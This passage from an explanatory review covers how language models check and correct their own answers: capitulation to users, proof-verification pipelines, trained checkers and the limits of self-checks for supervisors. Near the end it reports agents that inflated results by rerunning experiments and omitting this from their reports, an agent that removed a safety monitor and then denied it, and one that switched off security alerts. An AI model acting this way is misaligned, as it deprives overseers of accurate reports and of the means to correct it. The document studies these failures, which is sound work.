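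Lee tested whether the same internal tendency leads a model both to abandon right answers and to correct wrong ones. He trained a probe only on questions the model had got wrong, to distinguish the answers it later kept from those it corrected, and then applied the probe to questions the model had got right. With short replies, the probe also predicted which right answers the model would give up, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.69. With full replies, this predictive power mostly disappeared, and the probe added nothing beyond what the model's initial confidence already predicted. The probe used activations from before the reply, which were the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in what the model wrote. When the model had no room to reason, a general readiness to change its answer seems to have determined much of whether it did.

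This explains why steering was disappointing. Lee shifted Qwen3-4B's activations in the direction that separated right answers the model kept from those it abandoned. At the strongest setting, the rate at which the model abandoned right answers fell from 6.1% to zero, but its correction rate also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy did not change. Applying the shift only where a classifier predicted that the first answer was right gained at most 0.4 points, compared with 6.9 for a version that used the answer key. In OLMo-2 7B, the shift had no more effect than a random one. Steering might be more selective with full replies, since most of these tests did not let the model reason, and abandoning right answers is most closely tied to correcting wrong ones under that condition.

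Readers also cannot always identify capitulation from a model's written reasoning. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, added a false suggestion to each question and compared direct answers with step-by-step ones. On questions a model answered correctly without the suggestion, reasoning made five of six models less likely to adopt it. Qwen2.5-7B's adoption rate fell from 38% to 8%, while that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the exception, rose from 8% to 17%. When a model did adopt the suggestion after reasoning, its reasoning sometimes contained invented facts or false calculations that led to the user's answer. In three open models, the internal preference between the correct and suggested answers also shifted during the reasoning, so the outcome was not always fixed at the start.

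### Tests that separate knowledge from capitulation

No single exchange can settle why a model changed its answer, but different explanations predict different patterns over many questions.

| Test | If the model is using knowledge | If the model is capitulating |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge right and wrong answers alike | It changes mainly the wrong ones | It changes both at similar rates |
| Suggest true and false alternatives | It adopts mainly the true ones | It adopts either kind |
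| Ask neutrally for another look | It makes most of the same repairs | It mostly keeps its answers |
| Ask again in a fresh conversation | The new answer often appears again | The old answer returns |
| Allow a full reply | It repairs many more errors | Extra room makes little difference |

The fresh conversation should leave out the objection and any answer the user supplied. It should also use several random samples or a reworded question, because greedy decoding would mostly repeat the first answer. If a correct answer appears in some of the new responses, the model could produce it without the user's help; otherwise, it may have come from the user.

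Suggesting an answer to a model can reveal differences between models that look similar on other tests. Gupta and colleagues had a user object to a model's answer and suggest another, which was true if the model had been wrong and false if it had been right. Qwen3-4B adopted 42% of the true suggestions and 1% of the false ones, while Qwen2.5-3B adopted 78% and 44%. Qwen2.5-3B accepted more corrections, but its acceptance was much weaker evidence that a suggestion was true.

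Even this comparison is confounded, because the true and false suggestions were made on different questions. Models tend to be less certain on questions they get wrong, and an uncertain model may adopt any suggestion. Feng and colleagues found this pattern with suggestions that were always false. When answering directly, Qwen2.5-7B adopted 38% of them on questions it otherwise got right and 54% on questions it otherwise got wrong, where it exchanged one wrong answer for another. A stricter test would use only questions the model got wrong, and suggest the right answer in one conversation and a new wrong answer in another. If the model adopts both equally often, its corrections show only that it was unsure.

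## Systems trained or arranged to check their own work

In the experiments with objections, a user had to prompt each review. Developers can also build the review into a system, so that a model checks every answer before anyone sees it. Much of this work uses proofs from mathematics competitions, because proofs are pages long and a single faulty step can invalidate them. The usual test is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each.

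### A solver and a checker made from one model

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used only prompts and no training. One model does all the work:

1. It writes a solution. If it cannot finish, the prompt tells it to present partial results that it can prove instead of guessing.
2. It reviews its draft and tries to improve it.
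3. Under a new prompt, it grades the solution line by line and writes a bug report without fixing anything. The report separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete.
4. It reviews the bug report and deletes any faults that are not real. This step is optional.
5. It revises the solution and returns to step 3.
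6. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes the check five times, and gives up on one that keeps showing serious faults.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5 as the model, the pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. When MathArena, an outside group, had the same models write 32 solutions to each problem and pick the best, they scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively. These scores include partial credit (38.1% is 16 of the 42 points), so they aren't strictly comparable with a count of solved problems, but the difference is large.

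Some of the improvement must come from extra room to reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request, and it nearly always used them all in step 1 without finishing the problem. Step 2 allows it the same number again before the checker runs, and Huang and Yang saw clear improvement at that point. Choosing among 32 attempts does not control for this, because every attempt has the same limit. A better control would let the model continue its own draft for as many requests as the pipeline uses, but without bug reports.

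Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, provides better evidence that a separate check helps. It consists of a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all built on the Gemini Deep Think model. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) compares Aletheia with the same model alone on 30 Olympiad-level problems. Aletheia scored 93%, higher than Deep Think alone at every amount of computation tested, including amounts larger than Aletheia used.

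They found that when the verifier saw only the finished solution, and not the reasoning that led to it, the model recognised flaws it had overlooked. They suggest this may be because training encourages a model to bluff, or because a long train of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is. The second explanation fits the earlier finding that models corrected fewer errors when they could see their own faulty reasoning.

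Aletheia can also report that it has failed. On a set of doctoral-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those solutions were right. Google DeepMind (2026) says that reporting failure made the agent more efficient for the mathematicians who worked with it. But even with its verifier, Aletheia still makes more errors than human experts, according to the researchers' own assessment, quoted by the software news site InfoQ (2026).

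### Wrong proofs that pass five checks

Huang and Yang write that their checker seldom missed a critical error, but they did not measure how often it did. A later test suggests that it can miss many. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the Google DeepMind team that compiled the 30 problems used to test Aletheia. Huang and Yang's pipeline, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted a solution to 28 of these problems, but most of the accepted solutions were completely wrong. Expert graders gave the pipeline a score of 24%.

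Dang and colleagues traced one such failure to a loophole. The solution included an admission that it was incomplete, along with a claim that it rigorously proved two partial results, much as the prompt in step 1 specifies. The checker apparently confirmed the partial results and accepted the whole solution. When they ran the checker on this solution 20 more times, it accepted the solution 6 times. After they deleted the admission, the checker never accepted the solution.

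A solution with a 30% chance of passing each check has about a 1 in 400 chance of passing five in a row. But the Google DeepMind test ran the pipeline up to 100 times per problem until some run returned a solution, so even an unlikely acceptance had many chances to occur. When Dang and colleagues ran the pipeline once on the same problems, it accepted 14 right solutions and one wrong one, and accepted nothing for the other 15. Their automatic grader may have missed some errors. Still, the comparison suggests that rerunning the pipeline until something passes can produce a wrong solution where a single run would have returned none.

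Dang and colleagues call the general problem a "cognitive well". The solver keeps revising in response to the checker's feedback until the only flaws left are ones the checker cannot detect. To counter this, they extract the unproved claims a draft depends on and give each one to fresh copies of the model, some of which try to prove it while others try to disprove it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, this system scored 55%. Without the extraction step it scored 34.3%, even though they allowed it as many tokens on every problem as the full system used on its hardest one.

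The extra score therefore does not come from a larger budget. Dang and colleagues propose that it comes from hiding the flawed draft, but this is less clear. In a test on 73 extracted claims, the model settled 30 when it saw each claim alone and 25 when it also saw earlier attempts at the whole problem. They stress that 20 of the 30 successes disappeared once the model could see those attempts. But the model must also have settled 15 other claims only when it could see the attempts, so most of the change looks like ordinary variation between runs.

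### Training a model to grade its own proofs

The Chinese company DeepSeek built checking into the model's training. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) started from the problem that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same reply tended to call the proof correct, even where a separately trained checker easily found faults.

To train that checker, they had mathematicians grade proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). They then used reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward outputs more probable. The checker's reward was one minus the distance between its grade and the mathematician's.

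This reward has a loophole too, because a checker could give a bad proof the right grade while inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker, on expert ratings of critiques, to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the grade. They then multiplied the first checker's reward by the second's score. By the second checker's own rating, the average quality of critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the first checker's grades became no more accurate.

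The model that writes proofs then had to add an assessment of its own work. If *s* is the checker's grade for the proof, *s′* the grade the model gives itself, and *m* the second checker's rating of the self-assessment, then a correctly formatted reply earns

reward = 0.76*s* + 0.24*m*(1 − |*s′* − *s*|).

With *m* at its maximum of 1, the possible rewards are:

| Model's grade for itself | Checker's grade 0 | Checker's grade 0.5 | Checker's grade 1 |
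|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A model that has written a worthless proof gets more reward for admitting it than for claiming success. But writing bad proofs and admitting it still brings less reward than writing good ones, because a good proof gets at least 0.76 for the proof itself, whatever the self-assessment says. The model gets the most reward by finding and repairing the faults before it finishes.

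"Honest" here means agreeing with the trained checker. If the checker misses a flaw and gives a score of 1, a model that admits the flaw and scores itself 0.5 earns a reward of 0.88 instead of 1. In such cases, the model is trained to overlook the same flaws as the checker.

After training, the model's proofs improved the more times Shao and colleagues let it revise them, up to seven. When it used its own grades to choose among 32 proofs, the ones it chose were better than average. Both results rely on DeepSeek's own checker, but human experts graded the competition entries. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest on which the best human score was 90.

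For those entries, the model wrote 64 proofs of each problem, checked each proof 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds or until one passed all 64 checks. Dang and colleagues estimate that running this procedure to its limits would take over $3,000 of computation per problem. Shao and colleagues did not train a version without the self-assessment reward, so nobody can tell from their results how much it contributed.

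A checker also has to keep up as the writer's errors get subtler. To address this, Shao and colleagues ran many checks on each new proof and used the second checker to confirm any faults they reported. A proof with confirmed faults got the lowest confirmed grade, and one with none counted as correct. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human grading entirely. The method relies on a smaller version of the generation-verification gap, since confirming a reported fault is easier than finding it.

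### Strict panels of checkers

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, adopted most of DeepSeek's reward for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra but dropped the part for self-assessment. Their system still scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, one more than a gold medal required. Rewarding a model for grading its own work is therefore not necessary for results at this level, at least when separate checkers do the grading.

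Their system used three versions of Nemotron: the general release, one trained further by reinforcement learning, and one fine-tuned on worked examples that included 236,360 checks of proofs. All three wrote proofs. The two specialist versions then each judged every proof eight times, and the search accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks. If none passed, the models revised the best proofs, for up to eight rounds.

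Moshkov and colleagues tested this rule on 300 proofs, with a jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic deciding which were right. They deliberately included many difficult proofs that had scored well, so the error rates are useful mainly for comparing rules.

| Checker | Full marks needed | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
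| Reinforcement-trained | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both specialists | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both specialists | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

A checker that rejects four out of five correct proofs can still be useful in this system. A rejected proof stays in the pool, where the models can revise it, and the system can still submit it if nothing better turns up. Accepting a wrong proof is worse because it ends the search. False rejections do more harm in ordinary self-correction, where a model that wrongly rejects its answer usually replaces it. Dang and colleagues also found that strictness helped. One of their graders matched human grades only 28.1% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a variant that saw more material, but it led to better final solutions because it passed fewer wrong ones.

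The two specialist models also caught some of each other's mistakes. On its own, the fine-tuned version accepted eight wrong proofs, and the reinforcement-trained version rejected six of those. Of the other two, one had only a minor formal flaw. The other relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its answer. All three versions of Nemotron had given this proof full marks eight times out of eight.

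Checkers from other companies can share such blind spots. At the IMO deadline, Nemotron's own checkers put its score at about 32 points, and so did the outside jury of models when it graded the proofs later. The official graders gave it 30. The difference came from two problems on which both sets of models gave credit to faulty proofs.

### Correcting an error while still writing

All these systems finish a solution before they check it. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, asked why a model that can fix a mistake afterwards does not fix it immediately. They trained models from scratch on school-style word problems that they generated with a program, so they could control every mistake in the training text.

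Each line of a solution names a quantity and calculates it from earlier ones. The model's typical mistake was to name a quantity before it had calculated the values needed for it. A probe of the model's activations just after the name predicted with 99% accuracy whether the quantity could be calculated yet. Ye and colleagues describe the model as "regretful" because its activations often showed the mistake right after it had written the wrong name. They attribute this to the model having to consider every possible quantity before it writes a name, but only one afterwards.

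The 99% overstates how well the probe finds mistakes, because most of the lines are right. The probe caught only about 60% of the model's actual mistakes. Using it to trigger another random try raised accuracy on one set of hard problems from 78% to only 80%. A perfect detector would have raised it to between 84% and 87%, depending on the settings. Even then, the model would have produced a better line only by chance, since each new try was random.

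Putting mistakes in the training text worked much better. Before some lines, Ye and colleagues inserted a quantity that could not yet be calculated, followed by a marker meaning "go back". At the highest rate of inserted mistakes, accuracy on the same hard problems rose to about 95%, with no more training text than before. Models trained with a 20% chance of a mistake before each line rarely made mistakes themselves, going back less than 0.3 times per problem on average, because the right line remained the more probable one.

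Adding this ability later was harder. When a model's first training text contained no mistakes, fine-tuning a small set of its weights on corrected mistakes brought no significant improvement. Retraining all the weights did help, given enough examples. Tsui, by contrast, greatly reduced Llama's blind spot with about 5,300 examples, possibly because Llama's earlier training had already included ordinary text in which people correct themselves, whereas the models of Ye and colleagues had never been trained on a correction. Their experiment also used one artificial kind of mistake, so its results may not generalize to errors of fact or arithmetic.

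In 2024, Google DeepMind tried to teach already trained models to correct their answers with a method called SCoRe, which applied reinforcement learning to pairs of attempts. A model rewarded for a good second answer can learn to write a better first answer and repeat it, so SCoRe began by rewarding better second answers while keeping first answers close to the original model's. It then added a bonus for changing a wrong answer to a right one.

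Reasoning models correct themselves within a single reply. Developers commonly reward only the final answer, so reasoning that goes wrong and recovers gets the same reward as reasoning that never went wrong. Training can therefore make useful backtracking more common without anyone labeling it as correction. Some developers also supply examples of backtracking before reinforcement learning. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) treats the amount of backtracking in artificial examples as a setting to adjust at this stage. *LogicTrack* (2026) shows a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B abandoning an irrelevant deduction and returning to the correct chain of reasoning.

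Changing an answer does not always improve it. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason in their activations instead of in words. The models settled on one answer and then switched to another in 32% of cases, and 52% of the switches ended on the right answer. The abandoned option was usually the wrong one closest in meaning to the question, which suggests the switches were not random. Accuracy was 34% higher where the models switched. The paper attributes this gain to the switching, but the comparison is between different questions, and the models may switch more often on questions they can answer.

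A model that reasons at length can also reverse itself too often. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined 6,000 reasoning traces from Qwen3-8B on 60 competition problems. It distinguishes local repairs, after which the model moves on, from repeated reversals that cluster late in the reasoning, when useful progress has slowed.

### Training on the model's own verdicts

DeepSeek first trained its checkers on grades from experts. Shafayat and colleagues used no such grades. They rewarded a model for agreeing with its own most common answer, and its accuracy eventually collapsed.

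The self-trained model improved at first, and at its best it was about twice as accurate as the original on problems held out of training. On the largest training set, it reached 75% of the performance of a model trained on true answers, but later collapsed. Shafayat and colleagues saw the same collapse on a second set after more than two passes through the problems.

The model's reward jumped just as its accuracy on other problems fell, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought training had suddenly succeeded. Shafayat and colleagues recommend testing the model regularly on a small set of problems with known answers and stopping when accuracy peaks. That works, but it relies on outside information, which self-training was meant to avoid.

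### Flagging an error without supplying the fact

Proofs are well suited to self-checking because a reader can find a faulty step by reasoning about what is on the page. But a model cannot recover a chemical measurement it never learned through reasoning alone. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, tested four models on more than 500 prompts about chemical compounds and materials. The models made no errors in the molecular formulas of well-known compounds, but got 58% of the formulas wrong for the most recent compounds.

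Polat and colleagues built a program that extracts each claim from a model's answer and compares it with a database. If the two differ, the program gives the model the database value and prompts it to answer again. This cut the error rate for formulas from 22% to 4%.

The correction rate in such a system is the share of errors the program flags multiplied by the share of flagged errors the model repairs. For formulas, this was 82% × 97%, or about 80%. Models repaired 80% to 97% of flagged errors for every property tested, so the results depended mainly on how many errors the program flagged. The program flagged only 19% of errors in formation energy (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), and the error rate fell only from 31% to 24%.

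A second detector, added later, had no access to the correct values and flagged an answer when eight attempts by the model disagreed with each other. This raised the share of formation-energy errors flagged to about 94%, but the error rate did not improve. Only 46% of the answers that the model regenerated after a flag became correct, and often it produced another wrong value.

Besides the problem of the missing fact, the second detector raised many false alarms, flagging 94% of the correct values from Claude Sonnet 5. A cleaner test would check the same errors twice, once with the database value and once without it. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* came close to running the check without it, and most of the models it tested did worse than guessing.

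Asking the models to criticise their own answers, with no detector or database, made their formation energies less accurate overall: they corrected 35 wrong values but introduced errors into 55 right ones. But choosing among eight attempts cut the error rate to 21%, slightly better than the database method. For some compounds, the models had evidently learned the right value but did not produce it reliably.

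A model with a high repair rate may also accept wrong corrections as readily as right ones, since Tran found that models often adopt a supplied answer whether or not it is true. Databases can supply wrong corrections too. For the band gap, a property that affects how a material conducts electricity, a simple comparison with a database flagged 116 values as errors, but 107 of them were correct. The models had given experimental measurements, while the database held theoretical calculations that are known to come out lower.

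### Checkers that do not share the model's mistakes

Unlike a language model reading a proof, a formal proof checker such as Lean tests each step against fixed rules of logic. A person or a model must first write every step in a precise language. The checker would reject a persuasive but invalid symmetry argument, no matter how many language models had approved it.

When software can check a proof, people have less to check. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a test from February 2026 in which mathematicians released ten unpublished results from their own research for AI systems to prove. Experts had to read the answers. They judged about five of OpenAI's to be correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. In August, OpenAI released results on ten open problems with proofs of all ten in Lean, which checks proofs by computer, so readers didn't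 have to judge whether each step was valid.

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so a person still has to compare the two. Formal proofs are also long and hard to read, so Huang and Yang chose ordinary language.

Software tests are similarly independent of the model. They run a program on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected result, and a model's mistaken confidence in its code has no effect on the output. But passing shows only that the program works on those inputs. If the model that wrote the code also writes the tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both.

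Some systems use a tool for exact calculations and leave the judgment to the model. In *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model checks a mathematical answer in two directions. It works backward by testing whether the answer satisfies the problem's conditions, for example by substituting it into an equation, and forward by checking each main step of the solution. Algebra and logic programs do the calculations, but the model chooses what to calculate and decides whether the answer passes. The system accepts an answer only if the same version passes both checks, so a revised answer must pass both again.

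Across seven model settings and 170 competition problems, this method scored an average of 13.5 percentage points higher than the best earlier method that Zou and colleagues tested. They gave the iterative methods the same limit on rounds, but the methods may still have used different amounts of computation.

A tool helps only with the kind of error it can detect. Feng and colleagues found that letting Aletheia run Python code barely reduced its calculation errors, probably because Gemini already made few such errors. Training Aletheia to use web search sharply reduced references to papers that do not exist. The remaining citation errors were harder to spot because the paper was real but did not contain the result that Aletheia attributed to it.

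## What a second look can tell people who supervise AI systems

Supervisors often have no proof checker, database or software test to check an answer, so the model's own judgment may be their only warning of an error. The trivia experiment on Gemma lets us estimate how reliable that judgment is. Gemma first answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. When Kumaran and colleagues had it judge its answers, it rejected about 2% of the right ones and 32% of the wrong ones.

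Out of 1,000 answers, 755 would be right and 245 wrong. Gemma would flag about 15 of the right answers and 78 of the wrong ones, so a flagged answer is wrong 84% of the time. Of the 907 answers Gemma accepts, 167 are wrong, or 18%, compared with 24.5% before the check.

A flag is therefore strong evidence of an error, while acceptance only slightly lowers the chance of one. A person with time to check 93 answers would find 78 errors by checking the flagged ones, compared with about 23 in a random 93. But they would still miss 167 wrong answers, more than two-thirds of the total. To learn how common errors are among the accepted answers, they would have to check a random sample against an outside source.

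Both figures change with first accuracy, even if the model goes on flagging 2% of its right answers and 32% of its wrong ones:

| Right at first | Answers flagged | Flagged answers that are wrong | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 94% | 41% |
| 75.5% | 9% | 84% | 18% |
| 90% | 5% | 64% | 7% |
| 95% | 3.5% | 46% | 3.5% |
| 99% | 2.3% | 14% | 0.7% |

As the model gets more accurate, its flags become less reliable, because there are more right answers to flag by mistake. At 95% accuracy, a flagged answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Accepted answers are also more likely to be right as accuracy rises, but this is mostly due to the model's accuracy and only slightly to the check. At 95% accuracy, only 5% of unchecked answers would be wrong.

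The accuracy of flags is also sensitive to small changes in the false alarm rate. If Gemma had flagged 3% of its right answers instead of 2%, its flags would have been correct 78% of the time instead of 84%.

Gemma misses so many errors partly because it is strongly biased towards accepting answers. Kumaran and colleagues measured this bias at −1.34, where zero would mean no preference for either verdict. They separately measured how well Gemma tells right answers from wrong ones (*d′*), which was 1.67. A supervisor who can read the probabilities behind the verdicts could compensate by also flagging the answers that Gemma accepts only weakly. If the strength of the verdicts follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones, a neutral threshold would flag about 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. Only 8% of the accepted answers would then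 be wrong, but the supervisor would have to check about 348 of every 1,000 answers, and 44% of those would be right. The best threshold depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with an unnecessary check.

A supervisor also has to measure these rates on the model's real errors. Gemma accepted only 31% of the plausible wrong answers that GPT-4o had written for the same experiment. Someone who took 31% as Gemma's miss rate would expect about 9% of its accepted answers to be wrong, which is half the actual figure. The supervisor should also ask for the verdict in neutral terms, because a model that withdraws an answer after "Are you sure?" may only be reacting to the doubt in the question.

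### Judging work one could not have done

Supervising a model is harder when it is better at the task than the supervisor. One argument that people can still do so starts from the generation-verification gap. If checking work is easier than producing it, people can judge some work they could not have done themselves. For example, a patient person could confirm a solution to a long logical formula that nobody could solve by hand. To train or oversee a model, people need to be able to judge its work but not to do it themselves.

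When work is too long or too difficult for a person to check alone, supporters of the argument propose that a model help. If the model points out a flaw, the person only has to confirm that the flaw is real, much as DeepSeek's second checker did.

An early test of this idea used OpenAI models far weaker than today's. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write critiques and showed them to people looking for flaws in answers. With the critiques, these reviewers found more flaws of every severity, though most of the additional flaws were minor. They took only slightly longer and gave the answers lower ratings.

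The gain was largest for coverage flaws, where an answer leaves out something important, and modest for accuracy flaws. Critiques of coverage are easy to confirm because the reviewer can check the source and see that the answer left the point out. Reviewers edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used. That could mean the critiques were good or that the reviewers accepted them too readily, and counting critiques isn't enough to tell which.

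The critique model had also learned from critiques written by the same pool of reviewers. Saunders and colleagues describe the result as using models to make reviewers more careful at a task they already do. That is valuable, but it gives weaker support to the claim that people can supervise work beyond their own ability.

Their measurements also suggested that even large models have relevant knowledge that does not appear in their critiques. A reviewer can confirm or reject a specific critique, but the absence of a critique is as weak a signal as Gemma's acceptance of an answer.

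### When the worker improves faster than the checker

As models improve, their errors become harder to catch, but the argument assumes that checking stays easier. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, one model caught 68% of a weak system's errors but only 17% of a strong one's. If a human supervisor caught errors at the same rates, and the weak system got 50 problems out of 100 wrong while the strong one got 20 wrong, the supervisor would miss 16 of the weak system's errors and about 17 of the strong one's, having caught 34 and about 3.

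The strong system does much better work, yet just as many errors get past the supervisor. The supervisor also catches far fewer errors, and might conclude from the three caught that the system hardly ever fails. The two rates come from a language model checking one kind of problem, so real supervisors may do better or worse.

A second checker helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. Suppose two checkers each have Gemma's rates, and the supervisor uses only answers that both accept. If their mistakes are independent, about 113 of the 245 wrong answers get past both, and 13.5% of the accepted answers are wrong. If they miss exactly the same errors, 167 still get through. Checkers from different companies fall in between, since they made some of the same errors on share prices and Olympiad proofs.

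A person is probably a more independent checker than a second language model, but becomes less independent by relying on a model to identify which parts of the work deserve attention. A reviewer who reads only the passages a model has criticised will miss whatever the model missed.

### Tasks without an answer key

A model is also easier to supervise when something besides human judgment can measure its success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model with it for about 30 minutes, and used scores on public safety tests to improve the method. The best of these methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers,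 who had up to eight hours each.

Test scores showed which methods worked, so nobody had to judge whether the agents' reasoning was sound. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose the task partly for that reason. They contrast it with problems where people can misjudge the work and miss an automated researcher's errors, such as how to supervise systems more capable than people. The argument from easier checking is therefore least certain for supervising such systems, where people would most like to use it.

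An agent can improve a test score without improving the behaviour the test is meant to measure. The researchers therefore tried the best methods on a test that the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvements carried over in all three cases.

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gave models tasks from its own work, many of which have no such test. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, roughly the information that a new employee would get, one attempt at each task and no human help.

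In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch staff graded the models' results by the standards they apply to each other's work. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. A person still has to find and fix each fault, so a score of 65% does not mean that the models save 65% of the labour. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

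Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in November, none of six newer models met the standard for employees on any task. In the research tasks, models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

These habits make a second look less useful. A model that is satisfied with its first attempt has no reason to revise it, and a model that ranks its own work above a better version will give the wrong verdict when asked to compare them. Khullar and colleagues had already found that models rate their own patches too leniently, but in that study the project's tests showed which patches worked. Epoch's staff had to judge which work was better, so some of the disagreement may reflect taste. Taste cannot explain every failure, though, because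 several clearly affected the results.

In one such failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. This would have looked like an interesting result in the summary alone, but a supervisor could have recognised the flaw in the setup by looking at the unfinished replies.

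### Mistakes and misreports

Astra's error about the token limit looks like a *mistake*, in which the model drew a wrong conclusion from its data. A second question, such as whether the setup could have caused the missing answers, might have exposed it. In a *misreport*, the model describes its work inaccurately even though it had the information to describe it correctly. Asking again may then produce the same account.

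Another Epoch test led to reports of this kind. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a better method for the later stages of training a model. Their methods were compared with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen. Corrected for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gains, and Fable's achieved none.

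Both models reported better results than their work justified. When they could not make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a higher score. In their recorded reasoning, both acknowledged that this would inflate the results. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. In their final reports, Fable mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol did not mention them.

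Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion or incoherent behaviour. Either way, the practical problem for a supervisor is the same. The models' working showed that they had identified the weakness in their results, but they left it out of their reports, so the researchers had to check every result.

In a related case, an agent made the false statement in reply to a person. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor, meant to detect models acting against people's wishes, from a program that the agent was moving to a new version. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), reports that OpenAI found the agent later denied the removal to the user. The agent ran on GPT-6 Astra, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*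 (2026).

On October 3, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts to OpenAI's security team while it repaired a testing system. It had been told not to send messages during an earlier search of the workplace chat program, and it treated that as a reason to stop the alerts. OpenAI found the case three days later. It had also seen several cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

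ABC News reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, so the Astra agent's denial is hard to explain by ignorance of the monitor. The agent could still have misdescribed its work through confusion. OpenAI said that the agents' behaviour might come from excessive persistence in carrying out a task or from a tendency to evade monitoring, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. Excessive persistence could explain the removal of the monitor, but it does not obviously explain the denial.

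The user's question would have been a reasonable way to find an accidental omission, but it failed because the answer came from the agent whose conduct was in doubt. Comparing the program before and after the move would have shown that the monitor was gone, whatever the agent said. OpenAI is trying to make monitoring harder for models to disable and is developing tests of whether they tend to evade it.

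Training can also make a model's reports on its own conduct less accurate. If the people or programs that grade the model see only its final report, they will tend to score a report of success higher than an admission of failure. The model can then learn to write what the grader rewards, much as it can learn to agree with a user. In such a case the model already has the facts, so giving it more time to reason would not necessarily help.

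Developers can instead try to train models to report accurately. OpenAI has worked on training models to make "confessions" about their conduct after they answer. But rewarding honest reports requires knowing what the model did. Under DeepSeek's reward for self-assessment, when the checker missed a flaw, a model that admitted the flaw received a lower reward than one that didn't mention it. Similarly, if a developer's records don't show that a model took a forbidden shortcut, an honest admission will look false and the training will discourage it.

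The arithmetic of flags also applies to these admissions. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 5 tasks out of 100, admits to 4 of them, and never admits to one it didn't take. Only one of its 96 clean reports is then false, which seems much more reassuring than Gemma's verdicts on its trivia answers. However, developers can measure the admission rate only on shortcuts they can detect in some other way. The model may admit to far fewer of the others, because its training could not reward it for doing so.
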